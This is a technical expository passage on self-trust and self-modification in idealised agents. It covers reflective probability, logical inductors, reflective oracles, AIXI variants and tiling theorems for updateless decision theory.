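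Self-referring sentences cause problems for probabilities too. Suppose a native of Smullyan's island tells the visitor, "You think it less than 50% likely that I am a knight." If she puts the probability below 50%, his statement is true, so he is a knight and she should be certain of it. If she puts it at 50% or more, his statement is false, and she should be certain that he is a knave. So no probability is right if she knows exactly what probability she assigns.

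Now suppose she knows her own opinion only to within a tiny margin. She can settle at about 50% without knowing whether she is slightly above or below it. If she thinks both are equally likely, she gives his statement a 50% chance of being true, which matches the probability she gives to his being a knight. Probabilistic logic, logical induction and reflective oracles all avoid contradiction in roughly this way.

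### A probability function that describes itself

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász applied this idea to logic. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a theory can't define truth for its own language. They added a symbol for "probability" to the language of a theory such as ZFC, instead of a formula for "true". Let Pr(A) be the number that a probability function gives to the sentence A, and let Pr('A') be the expression inside the language meant to stand for this number.

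The function has to be coherent, which means that it gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and that Pr(A) is always the sum of Pr(A and B) and Pr(A and not B). *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that such a function behaves like a random choice among the possible worlds that satisfy the theory's axioms, where Pr(A) is the chance that A holds in the chosen world.

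Coherence doesn't guarantee that the symbol describes the function. A coherent function could give probability 1 to both A and the sentence Pr('A') = 0. One requirement that would rule this out is that, for all fractions a and b, a < Pr(A) < b exactly when the function gives probability 1 to a < Pr('A') < b. No coherent function meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence for which the theory proves G ↔ Pr('G') < 1. If Pr(G) is less than 1, then by the requirement the function gives probability 1 to Pr('G') < 1, which is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) is 1. If Pr(G) is 1, the function gives probability 1 to Pr('G') < 1, so by the requirement Pr(G) is less than 1.

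Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the requirement. Their reflection principle is:

If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr('A') < b) = 1.

An agent whose probability function satisfies this principle knows the function's values to as many decimal places as we like, but it may be unsure of the exact values. This is a mild restriction, similar to the one programmers accept when they avoid testing whether two rounded decimals are exactly equal.

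The native's statement no longer causes a contradiction. Let N be a sentence for which the theory proves N ↔ Pr('N') < 1/2, roughly "my probability is below one half".

1. Suppose Pr(N) < 1/2. By the reflection principle, the function is certain that Pr('N') < 1/2. This is equivalent to N, so Pr(N) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose Pr(N) > 1/2. The function is then certain that Pr('N') > 1/2, so it is certain that N is false and Pr(N) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
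3. So Pr(N) = 1/2. The function is certain that Pr('N') lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in every narrower interval around 1/2, but it gives only probability 1/2 to Pr('N') being below 1/2.

In half of the possible worlds, by weight, the symbol's value is below 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction. The function can't rule these worlds out, because the theory has no axioms for calculating the symbol's exact value.

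To show that some function satisfies the reflection principle, we take any coherent function Q and list all the intervals that contain its values. We then collect every coherent function that assigns probability 1 to the symbol's values lying in those intervals. Q satisfies the principle if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns maps from points to sets of points, implies that such a function exists but doesn't show how to find one. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, said that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone specified a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent could use it.

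No program can compute this particular function, even approximately. Suppose a program could estimate every value of Pr to within 1/4. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "the program's estimate for D is below 1/2". Running the program settles whether D is true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the theory proves D, so D has probability 1. Otherwise the theory refutes D, so D has probability 0. Either way, the estimate is off by at least 1/2.

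The function also can't trust itself in the way an agent would need to. It satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't believe that it does. Let R be the statement, inside the language, that Pr is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* showed that a function that satisfies the principle must give R probability 0. We can see why by using the sentence G again:

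1. The argument that ruled out Pr(G) < 1 can be carried out inside the theory. So the theory proves that if R holds, then Pr('G') = 1, and therefore that G is false.
2. Suppose Pr(R) > 0. Since R implies that G is false, Pr(G) < 1.
3. By the reflection principle, the function is certain that Pr('G') < 1.
4. But R implies that Pr('G') = 1. So the function is certain that R is false, which contradicts line 2.

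The post came out of an attempt to build a system that gave its own reflection principle a small positive probability and then raised that probability by repeated updating. This approach can't work if the starting probability must be 0. The function is like Alexander's machine that is truthful without knowing it, except that the function assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself.

The procrastination paradox also returns. Suppose there is an endless line of agents, and at each step one of them can press a button. Agent n presses it unless the probability that a later agent will press it is at least 0.9. Let Bₙ be the statement that agent n or some later agent presses the button.

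1. Suppose Pr(Bₙ) < 0.9 for some n. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, Pr(Bₙ₊₁) < 0.9 too.
2. By the reflection principle, the function is certain that Pr('Bₙ₊₁') < 0.9. It is therefore certain that agent n presses the button, so Pr(Bₙ) = 1, which is a contradiction.
3. So Pr(Bₙ) is at least 0.9 for every n, and no agent ever presses the button.

The high probability that the function assigns to somebody pressing the button is coherent because, in some possible worlds, the press happens at a "step" larger than every ordinary number. Giving the function almost exact information about its own values doesn't help rule out those worlds.

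### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, a coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of each theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The algorithm's probabilities only have to be coherent in the limit of unlimited thinking time.

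"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in statement A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.75 that day, written Prₙ(A) = 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. We judge a trader by valuing its shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day. It would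 risk only what it spent before the theorem was published, and would gain 50 cents every day after that. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget and merges the traders into one large firm. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm's total gains can never exceed $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's strategy changes continuously with the prices.

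This condition protects the market from the native's statement. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would leave no stable price. A continuous strategy must pass gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither. Because traders can't react sharply to tiny price differences, the price can settle so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for sentences of the form "my price on day n is below p", the price on day n approaches p as n increases.

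No trader can profit from a pattern indefinitely, so the prices must eventually reflect it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and we ask about its output for a new input every day. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain that the output will be one of these three numbers, long before the program finishes running. It learns to trust Peano arithmetic similarly. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays away from both 0 and 1. The inductor's confidence doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem because it comes from experience, not proof.

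### The self-trust theorem

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be statements that an efficient program can write down, let f(n) be a day later than n, and let pₙ be a threshold such as 0.95. The number Iₙ measures whether the inductor's probability for Aₙ on day f(n) will exceed the threshold. It is 0 if the probability is pₙ or less, rises steadily as the probability passes pₙ, and reaches 1 once the probability is a small margin above pₙ. Let 1(Aₙ) be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is:

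Eₙ(1(Aₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ)

The symbol ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the shortfall approaches 0 as n increases. When Eₙ(Iₙ) isn't close to 0, we can divide both sides by it and read the result roughly as

Pr_now(A, given that Pr_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose the inductor currently gives a conjecture a probability of 0.2. If we condition on the inductor later giving it more than 0.95, that probability rises to about 0.95 or higher, which means the inductor treats such a change as well founded.

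The soundness schema contains "if A is provable, then A" for each statement A. The self-trust theorem gives a high probability for A instead of the conclusion A, and does so only approximately. Löb's proof doesn't apply here because it requires an exact implication for a particular statement.

Iₙ has to rise gradually because the theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let Aₙ be the statement "my probability for this statement on day f(n) will be below one half". If that probability turns out to be exactly one half, Aₙ is false, so the inductor should disagree with its later self in that case. The theorem lets the inductor distrust an exact later value but still trust the later probability when it knows that value only approximately.

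Philosophers have long debated a related principle called Reflection, which requires a coherent agent's credences to match its estimates of its future credences (Zollman and Dorst, 2024, *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*). Its defenders argue that an agent who violated it would accept a set of bets that loses money. Critics reply that this argument implausibly assumes the agent is certain of its own credences. Logical inductors don't need that assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's probabilities come to match its expectations of its later probabilities, and that it learns approximately what its current probabilities are. Both results follow from the requirement that no trader can exploit the market.

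The theorem holds only in the limit, because a trader counts as exploiting the market only if its possible gains are unlimited. A market with absurd prices for the first billion days may lose a lot of money, but the loss is finite. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days therefore leaves it a logical inductor. The theorem gives no date after which the inductor's trust in itself is justified, and the known guarantees about how quickly it learns are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

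Researchers say an agent tiles when its properties persist because it has no wish to change them in itself or its successors. The self-trust theorem doesn't show that an agent built on a logical inductor would tile. An inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions, so the valve program would have to use the probabilities to decide whether to install its replacement. It might use the price of a bet that the valve stays safe once the new version is installed. The bet is called off if the program doesn't install it. If the price starts too low and the program refuses every time, the bets are always called off, so no trader makes money by correcting the price, and the program may go on refusing forever.

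The theorem also concerns the later prices of the same market, while a successor may have different code. It doesn't bound how much small errors could add up over a long series of handovers.

### Estimates that further arguments can overturn

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has explored a different replacement for proof, called a heuristic estimator. This program would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. It should accept proofs, but also other kinds of argument, such as those that treat two facts as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

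A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same independence assumption gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Once we notice that one number in each such pair is even, the estimate drops to a single pair, 2 and 3.

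An estimator of this kind might be able to trust itself because its conclusions are provisional. In Löb's proof, once the theory has proved a line, any later step can use it. But an estimator's acceptance of A is a reason to expect A only in the absence of further arguments. Researchers at the center have proposed that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, so its estimate of "X minus my estimate of X" should be 0. The valve program could then adopt its successor's estimates as its own best guesses without adding the axiom "whatever I accept is true". If someone used Löb's self-referring sentence to build a circular argument for a dangerous action, a further argument might expose the circularity and cancel the first argument's effect.

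Nobody has shown that this works. An estimator is supposed to respect proofs, so Löb's theorem still limits what it can establish by proof. The more basic problem is that when Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, they didn't know of any estimator that met even their six elementary conditions, one of which is that the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates. They also expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make a good estimator's guess worse, so a program could trust a better-informed successor only on average.

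### An oracle for programs that consult it

The contradictions in this section all come from something that does the opposite of what is predicted. In the simplest case, a program queries a predictor about whether the program will output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any predictor that must answer yes or no with certainty gets this program wrong.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described a kind of predictor that can cope with it, called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may also consult the oracle. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

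- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Let C be a program that queries an oracle about whether C outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and C would always output 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would answer no and C would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle can then answer at random, and if yes and no are equally likely, C does output 1 half the time. If the query uses 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle has to answer no 80% of the time.

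A single oracle needs odds that work for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. A fixed-point theorem again shows that such an oracle exists. But no ordinary program can be one. If one were, another program could compute the exact odds of the oracle's answer about its own output, then do the opposite of the more likely answer. This program would always give the same output, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty, but the oracle's more likely answer would be wrong. Programs that consult a true reflective oracle can't do this, because they receive only its answers, not the exact odds behind them. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that an ordinary program can approach the answers of some reflective oracle in the limit, but can never signal that it has reached them.

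Reflective oracles don't prevent procrastination either. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press a button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may do anything. The predictions are consistent only if they give probability 1 to somebody pressing the button, even if every agent in fact waits. Making the agents impatient would probably help here too, but an impatient agent would consider a civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies out almost as good as one that never ends.

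### Learners that include themselves among their hypotheses

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every computable environment that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives those with shorter programs a higher initial probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward.

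AIXI isn't computable, so no environment that contains a copy of AIXI is among its hypotheses. If two such agents play a game, each one's prior rules out the truth about the other. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the actual situation some positive probability. Bayesian predictions eventually match what happens if the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, but otherwise they may never do so.

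Reflective oracles supply the grain of truth. We let the hypotheses be all programs that can consult the oracle, and then check that the learner is itself such a program. The difficult part is choosing between actions, which requires an exact comparison of expected rewards. To compare actions a and b, with total rewards between 0 and 1, the learner describes a program that flips a fair coin. On heads, the program simulates the future after a and outputs 1 with a probability equal to the reward. On tails, it simulates the future after b and outputs 0 with a probability equal to the reward. This program outputs 1 with probability

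1/2 + (value of a − value of b)/2,

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when a is better. One question to the oracle therefore settles the choice, and if the actions are equally good, the oracle may pick either. Since the learner needs only the oracle and some coin flips, it belongs to its own class of hypotheses, and so do other learners like it.

In the game of matching pennies, for instance, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player can ask the oracle which side the other is more likely to show. If one player favored a side, the other would exploit this, and the first would then want to switch. The only consistent outcome is that both players show heads half the time, which is also the game's standard equilibrium.

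This learner can represent agents like itself, but it still treats its own decisions as separate from the world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to a dangerous room, each time planning to behave properly.

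Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, does predict its own actions. It keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. At each step it picks the best immediate action, assuming that its later actions will match its predictions. An agent that plans only one step ahead in this way could learn from experience that it doesn't control what it does in the radioactive room.

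When an agent predicts its own actions, its success depends on how much it trusts itself. Wyeth discusses an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could swim across or choose to sink. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that it would choose to swim, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so it stays. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum across. The agents in the procrastination paradox have the opposite problem, since they trust their future selves too much.

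The existing proof that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as possible deals with this case by assuming that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", which in this example amounts to knowing that it would swim although it has never jumped. Wyeth objects that this assumes essentially what the proof is supposed to show. Wyeth also points out that the proof requires the agent's own policy to be among its hypotheses, but gives no example in which it is. Reflective oracles can provide such an example.

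Self-trust is easier to justify if the agent's predictions of its environment and itself are exactly right. The agent then knows that it would swim after jumping, because swimming would be the best action at that point, so it jumps. Applying the same reasoning at every step shows that its choices are the best possible. Wyeth tried to prove that very high confidence in an accurate self-model would be enough, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

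*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts its observations and its own actions together, so its actions can provide evidence about the rest of the universe. With a reflective oracle, its hypotheses include all computable universes and universes containing agents of its own kind. The paper proves that these agents have a grain of truth and can predict each other consistently, even though each agent's behaviour depends on its predictions of the others.

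This leads agents to cooperate without inspecting each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that plays against its exact copy predicts that the copy will make the same choice. It therefore expects a better outcome from cooperating than from defecting and cooperates, although its choice doesn't cause the copy's. Since one program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones, the preference for short programs makes the agent expect such similarities from the start.

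Joint prediction may matter less once the agent has a lot of experience. Wyeth shows that with reflective oracles, one joint set of hypotheses and Self-AIXI's two separate sets give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the two designs differ mainly in what they expect before seeing evidence. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and an agent that starts with joint hypotheses can learn that it is separate.

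Embedding the agent in its universe doesn't fully solve the swimmer's problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs. A swimmer that stays on the first island because it wrongly expects to sink meets this condition. Its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only about what it observes, and it never observes itself in the water.

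These agents are also embedded only in an idealised sense. They need a reflective oracle, which no program can compute, while any agent in a computable universe must be computable. Wyeth warns that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power could therefore be a "theory of nothing". Wyeth also warns that taking the limit of ever more powerful real agents might give different answers depending on how quickly the agent's computing power grows relative to its environment's.

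## When would an agent that maximises expected utility leave itself unchanged?

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers only probabilities, but an agent also has to use its probabilities to choose actions. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that follows a rule of this kind would leave itself unchanged.

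By their definition, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A woman who puts her alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom doesn't trust her sleepy self in this sense, because she is arranging for that self to act differently. She may still trust her sleepy self to make coffee, so any claim about trust has to specify which modifications are available.

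In these terms, a set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier versions trust its later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. A property rarely tiles alone, so a tiling theorem usually has to describe the agent's whole design. The valve program, for example, will stay cautious only if it also keeps the reasoning that makes it value caution.

Under this definition, the agent no longer needs the general proof that Löb's theorem prevented the valve program from obtaining. An agent that maximises expected utility compares the expected utility of modifying its successor with that of leaving it alone, and leaves it alone unless modifying looks better. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport offer three theorems, which they describe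 as mathematical sketches.

Trust in this sense doesn't have to be justified. An agent with mistaken beliefs may see nothing wrong with a successor that shares them. An agent may even expect its successor to do badly and still trust it, if no available modification would help.

### Why ordinary decision theories want to bind themselves

Vladimir Nesov posed a problem called counterfactual mugging in 2009. In it, a being named Omega, who can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. You know all this, and the coin has landed heads.

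Before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, compared with $0 for being someone who refuses, even though paying now looks like a pure loss of $10.

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular decision theories, both recommend refusing to pay. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Both take into account that the coin has landed heads, so that paying can no longer gain the agent anything. Before the toss, however, an agent that follows either theory would pay up to $45 to be modified so that it pays if the coin lands heads. Neither theory tiles, because the agent doesn't trust its future self to choose well after seeing heads.

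Threats also give an agent a reason to bind itself in advance. A government might want to deter a nuclear attack by promising to retaliate. Once the attack has happened, retaliating would leave the government worse off and prevent nothing, so it is the wrong choice under both theories. The government would therefore like to bind itself before any attack, perhaps with a machine that retaliates automatically.

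Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the rule of choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. A UDT agent pays Omega because, roughly speaking, it treats its possible selves as a utilitarian treats people, and lets the self in the heads world give up $10 so that the self in the tails world can have $100. It already does what it would have committed to, so it has no need to make commitments.

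Many people find it absurd to pay after seeing heads. A defender of the ordinary theories could also say that wanting to change yourself to please Omega is no more a fault in reasoning than wanting to swallow a pill because a rich eccentric will pay you to. But even if the wish is rational, someone who wants an AI's safety properties to last has reason to worry about an agent that wants to replace its own decision rule.

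### Choosing a policy or choosing an action

A policy is a table that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. An observation includes anything the agent remembers. Dai proposed two versions of UDT that use this table differently. Let E(u | X) be the expected utility if X is true, calculated with the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything.

- UDT 1.0: after observation o, take the action a with the highest E(u | my policy's response to o is a).
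- UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π), then take the action it gives for o.

Each definition mentions "my policy", which is the thing it defines. A program can avoid this circularity the way a quine does.

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks a UDT agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks it to choose again and tells it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

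Let q be the probability the agent gives to its other self pressing red, and suppose that its own choice doesn't affect this. For UDT 1.0, red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is better if

5q > 10 − 10q, or 15q > 10, or q > 2/3.

At q = 0.9, for instance, red is worth $4.50 and green is worth $1. If the agent presses red both times, it gets $5 instead of $10. Its low opinion of its other self also proves correct, so experience won't necessarily change that opinion.

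UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and chooses green for both requests, so it doesn't need to predict what its other self will choose. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if the experimenter didn't mention that this was the second request. It would then observe the same thing in both situations, so a single action would answer both requests and it would be choosing between $10 and $5.

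The example also shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't always trust itself. Suppose q is still 0.9, but the agent could press green at the first request and rewire itself to press green at the second. This would be worth $10, while its best choice without rewiring is worth $4.50. It would rewire itself, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

### What the environment must not reward

Demski and colleagues treat a self-modification as an action that fixes the agent's responses to certain observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot can change its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is to make the same movements without changing the circuits.

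If a policy's self-modifications don't conflict or form a loop, we can construct a policy without them that produces the same outward behaviour. To get this effective policy, we replace each self-modification with its twin and write into the table the responses that the modification would have forced.

No theorem could show that agents leave themselves unchanged in every environment, because an environment might reward them for rewriting themselves. We therefore need to assume that the environment is fair. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, since any agent can walk in another direction, but not for using C++ instead of Python. Policy fairness is the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

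The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. If the environment satisfies policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the effective policy does just as well without it.

This doesn't explain much about trust, since the agent settles all its responses in a single calculation and has no later decision to trust or distrust. It also has to foresee everything it will do, which goes against the Vingean principle.

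UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses one action at a time and can be unsure what it will choose elsewhere. The theorem for UDT 1.0 needs a second assumption, policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. The button problem at q = 0.9 violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent judges green to be the worse action each time.

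Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did, after some observation. By policy fairness, its effective policy is as good overall as its actual policy. By policy coordination, the agent must then judge the effective policy's action after that observation to be at least as good as the self-modification. That action isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the supposed strict preference.

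The agent still doesn't examine how it makes decisions. It trusts itself because we assumed that it approves of its own choices, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

### A proof in which the agent reasons about its own rule

In the third theorem, the agent trusts its later choice because it knows which rule will produce that choice. Suppose that in the morning an engineer offers to set in advance how the valve program will respond to high pressure that night. The program uses UDT 1.0. It can accept the modification m, which would force some response r, or it can take an action that doesn't modify it, such as m′, the harmless counterpart of m.

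Let V(a) be the expected utility if the program does a in the morning, and V(a, b) the expected utility if it also responds to high pressure with b. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modification is worth exactly as much as taking its twin and giving the forced response anyway.
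- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of a morning action and a night response. If the program knows only that its night response will be the one from the best pair, it must still expect to do at least as well as that pair would do.
- Action coordination: the program is certain that the night response it would judge best alone is also the one from the best pair.
- Knowledge of decision procedure: the program is certain that its night response will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects.

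Let β stand for the description "the night response from the best pair" and δ for "the night response that UDT 1.0 selects". The program may know that it will give the response described without knowing whether that means opening the valve. In each line below, the maximum is only over morning actions that don't modify the program, but b can be any night response.

1. V(m) = V(m′, r), by fine-grained fairness.
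2. V(m′, r) ≤ maxₐ V(a, r), because m′ is one of the actions that the maximum covers.
3. maxₐ V(a, r) ≤ the highest value of V(a, b) for any pair, because r is one of the possible night responses.
4. The highest value of V(a, b) ≤ maxₐ V(a, β), by faith in joint argmax.
5. maxₐ V(a, β) = maxₐ V(a, δ), by action coordination, since the program is certain that β and δ pick out the same response.
6. maxₐ V(a, δ) = maxₐ V(a), by knowledge of decision procedure. The program already knows that it will do what UDT 1.0 selects, so assuming it adds nothing.

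So V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a), which means that some action that leaves the program's code unchanged is at least as good as the modification. The same argument applies to every modification that the first assumption allows.

Lines 1 to 3 show that forcing a response can't beat choosing the best pair directly. Lines 4 to 6 show that the program can expect to do as well as the best pair by letting its later self choose. In the button problem with q above 2/3, the proof fails at line 5, because UDT 1.0 selects red while the best pair has green.

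An earlier variant in the paper's appendix has a stronger form of action coordination, which requires the agent to expect that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another. The button problem violates this for every q, because an agent that learned that its other self would press red should press red too. Under the newer assumption, the problem causes no trouble when q is below 2/3, since UDT 1.0 then selects green. However, the earlier variant has a simpler kind of faith, which concerns the choice of one action instead of a pair.

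### Knowing how good a choice will be before making it

The theorem respects the Vingean principle in one way: the valve program predicts that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not what it will do. This resembles the approval argument that failed for proof-based agents, in which the program knew its successor's rule but couldn't show that following it would lead to good actions. Faith in joint argmax supplies that step here.

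It is a strong assumption. Suppose carrying on unchanged in the morning is worth 0.74 if the program opens the valve that night and 0.6 if it keeps it shut. A modification that forces it to open the valve is therefore also worth 0.74. Now suppose the program hasn't worked out which response is best. It gives a one in four chance that the answer will turn out to be "shut", and thinks this would still be worth only 0.6. It then values leaving the decision until later at

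¾ × 0.74 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.705,

and prefers the modification. Faith in joint argmax excludes this case by requiring the program to value its later choice at 0.74 or more, even though it doesn't know what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

Because the assumption includes the words "or more", an agent that greatly overrates its later choices also satisfies it, and so will not want to change itself.

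The engineer's offer of a faster version falls outside the theorem. It would change the program's responses to many observations, while the theorem covers a change to only one. The program would also want the faster version because its own later choices might not be as good as they could be, a belief that faith in joint argmax rules out. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent has nothing to gain from changing itself, and a system meant to improve itself usually doesn't meet those conditions.

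Demski and colleagues call their restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and expect that others can weaken them, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. Demski (2026) reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that the 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* removes this restriction by having the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This seems closer to the situation of Wyeth's cleaning robot, whose memory can be damaged by radiation. Demski considers the 2025 paper an incremental improvement.

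The third theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, since δ means "the response with the highest expected utility according to me". A version using the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors would handle this more rigorously, but the agent would still be unrealistic because no program can compute their probability function.

### Being updateless about one's own calculations

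Demski and colleagues think these last weaknesses all arise because the theorem doesn't properly account for an agent's uncertainty about what its own calculations will show, which they call computational uncertainty. They propose starting from logical induction and adapting UDT to it.

The first obstacle is the prior. UDT always uses the probabilities the agent started with, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that combined the two would be bound by commitments that made sense only under arbitrary probabilities it had assigned before doing any thinking.

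They illustrate the alternative they want with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin is now biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows you some practice tosses.

In one version, Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw. Let h be your probability of heads given those tosses. Paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. With these starting beliefs, h is exactly 10/11 after nine heads in nine practice tosses, so an agent using UDT 1.1 would pay after eight heads in a row and refuse after ten.

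In another version, Omega bases the reward on the agent's total chance of paying across all possible results of the practice tosses. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives $100 with that probability. Before any tosses, heads and tails are equally likely, so each percentage point added to the chance of paying brings in 50 cents on average and costs at most 10 cents. The agent should therefore pay no matter what the practice tosses showed.

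So UDT learns from the practice tosses when Omega's own reasoning takes them into account, and ignores them otherwise. To see the general rule, we can split expected utility into branches, one for each observation o:

E(u | X) = Σ p(o | X) · E(u | X, o).

If the agent's action after one particular observation makes no difference to the other branches or to how likely each branch is, UDT ranks actions just as it would after updating on that observation. In the original counterfactual mugging, paying after heads changes what happens after tails, so UDT doesn't update on heads.

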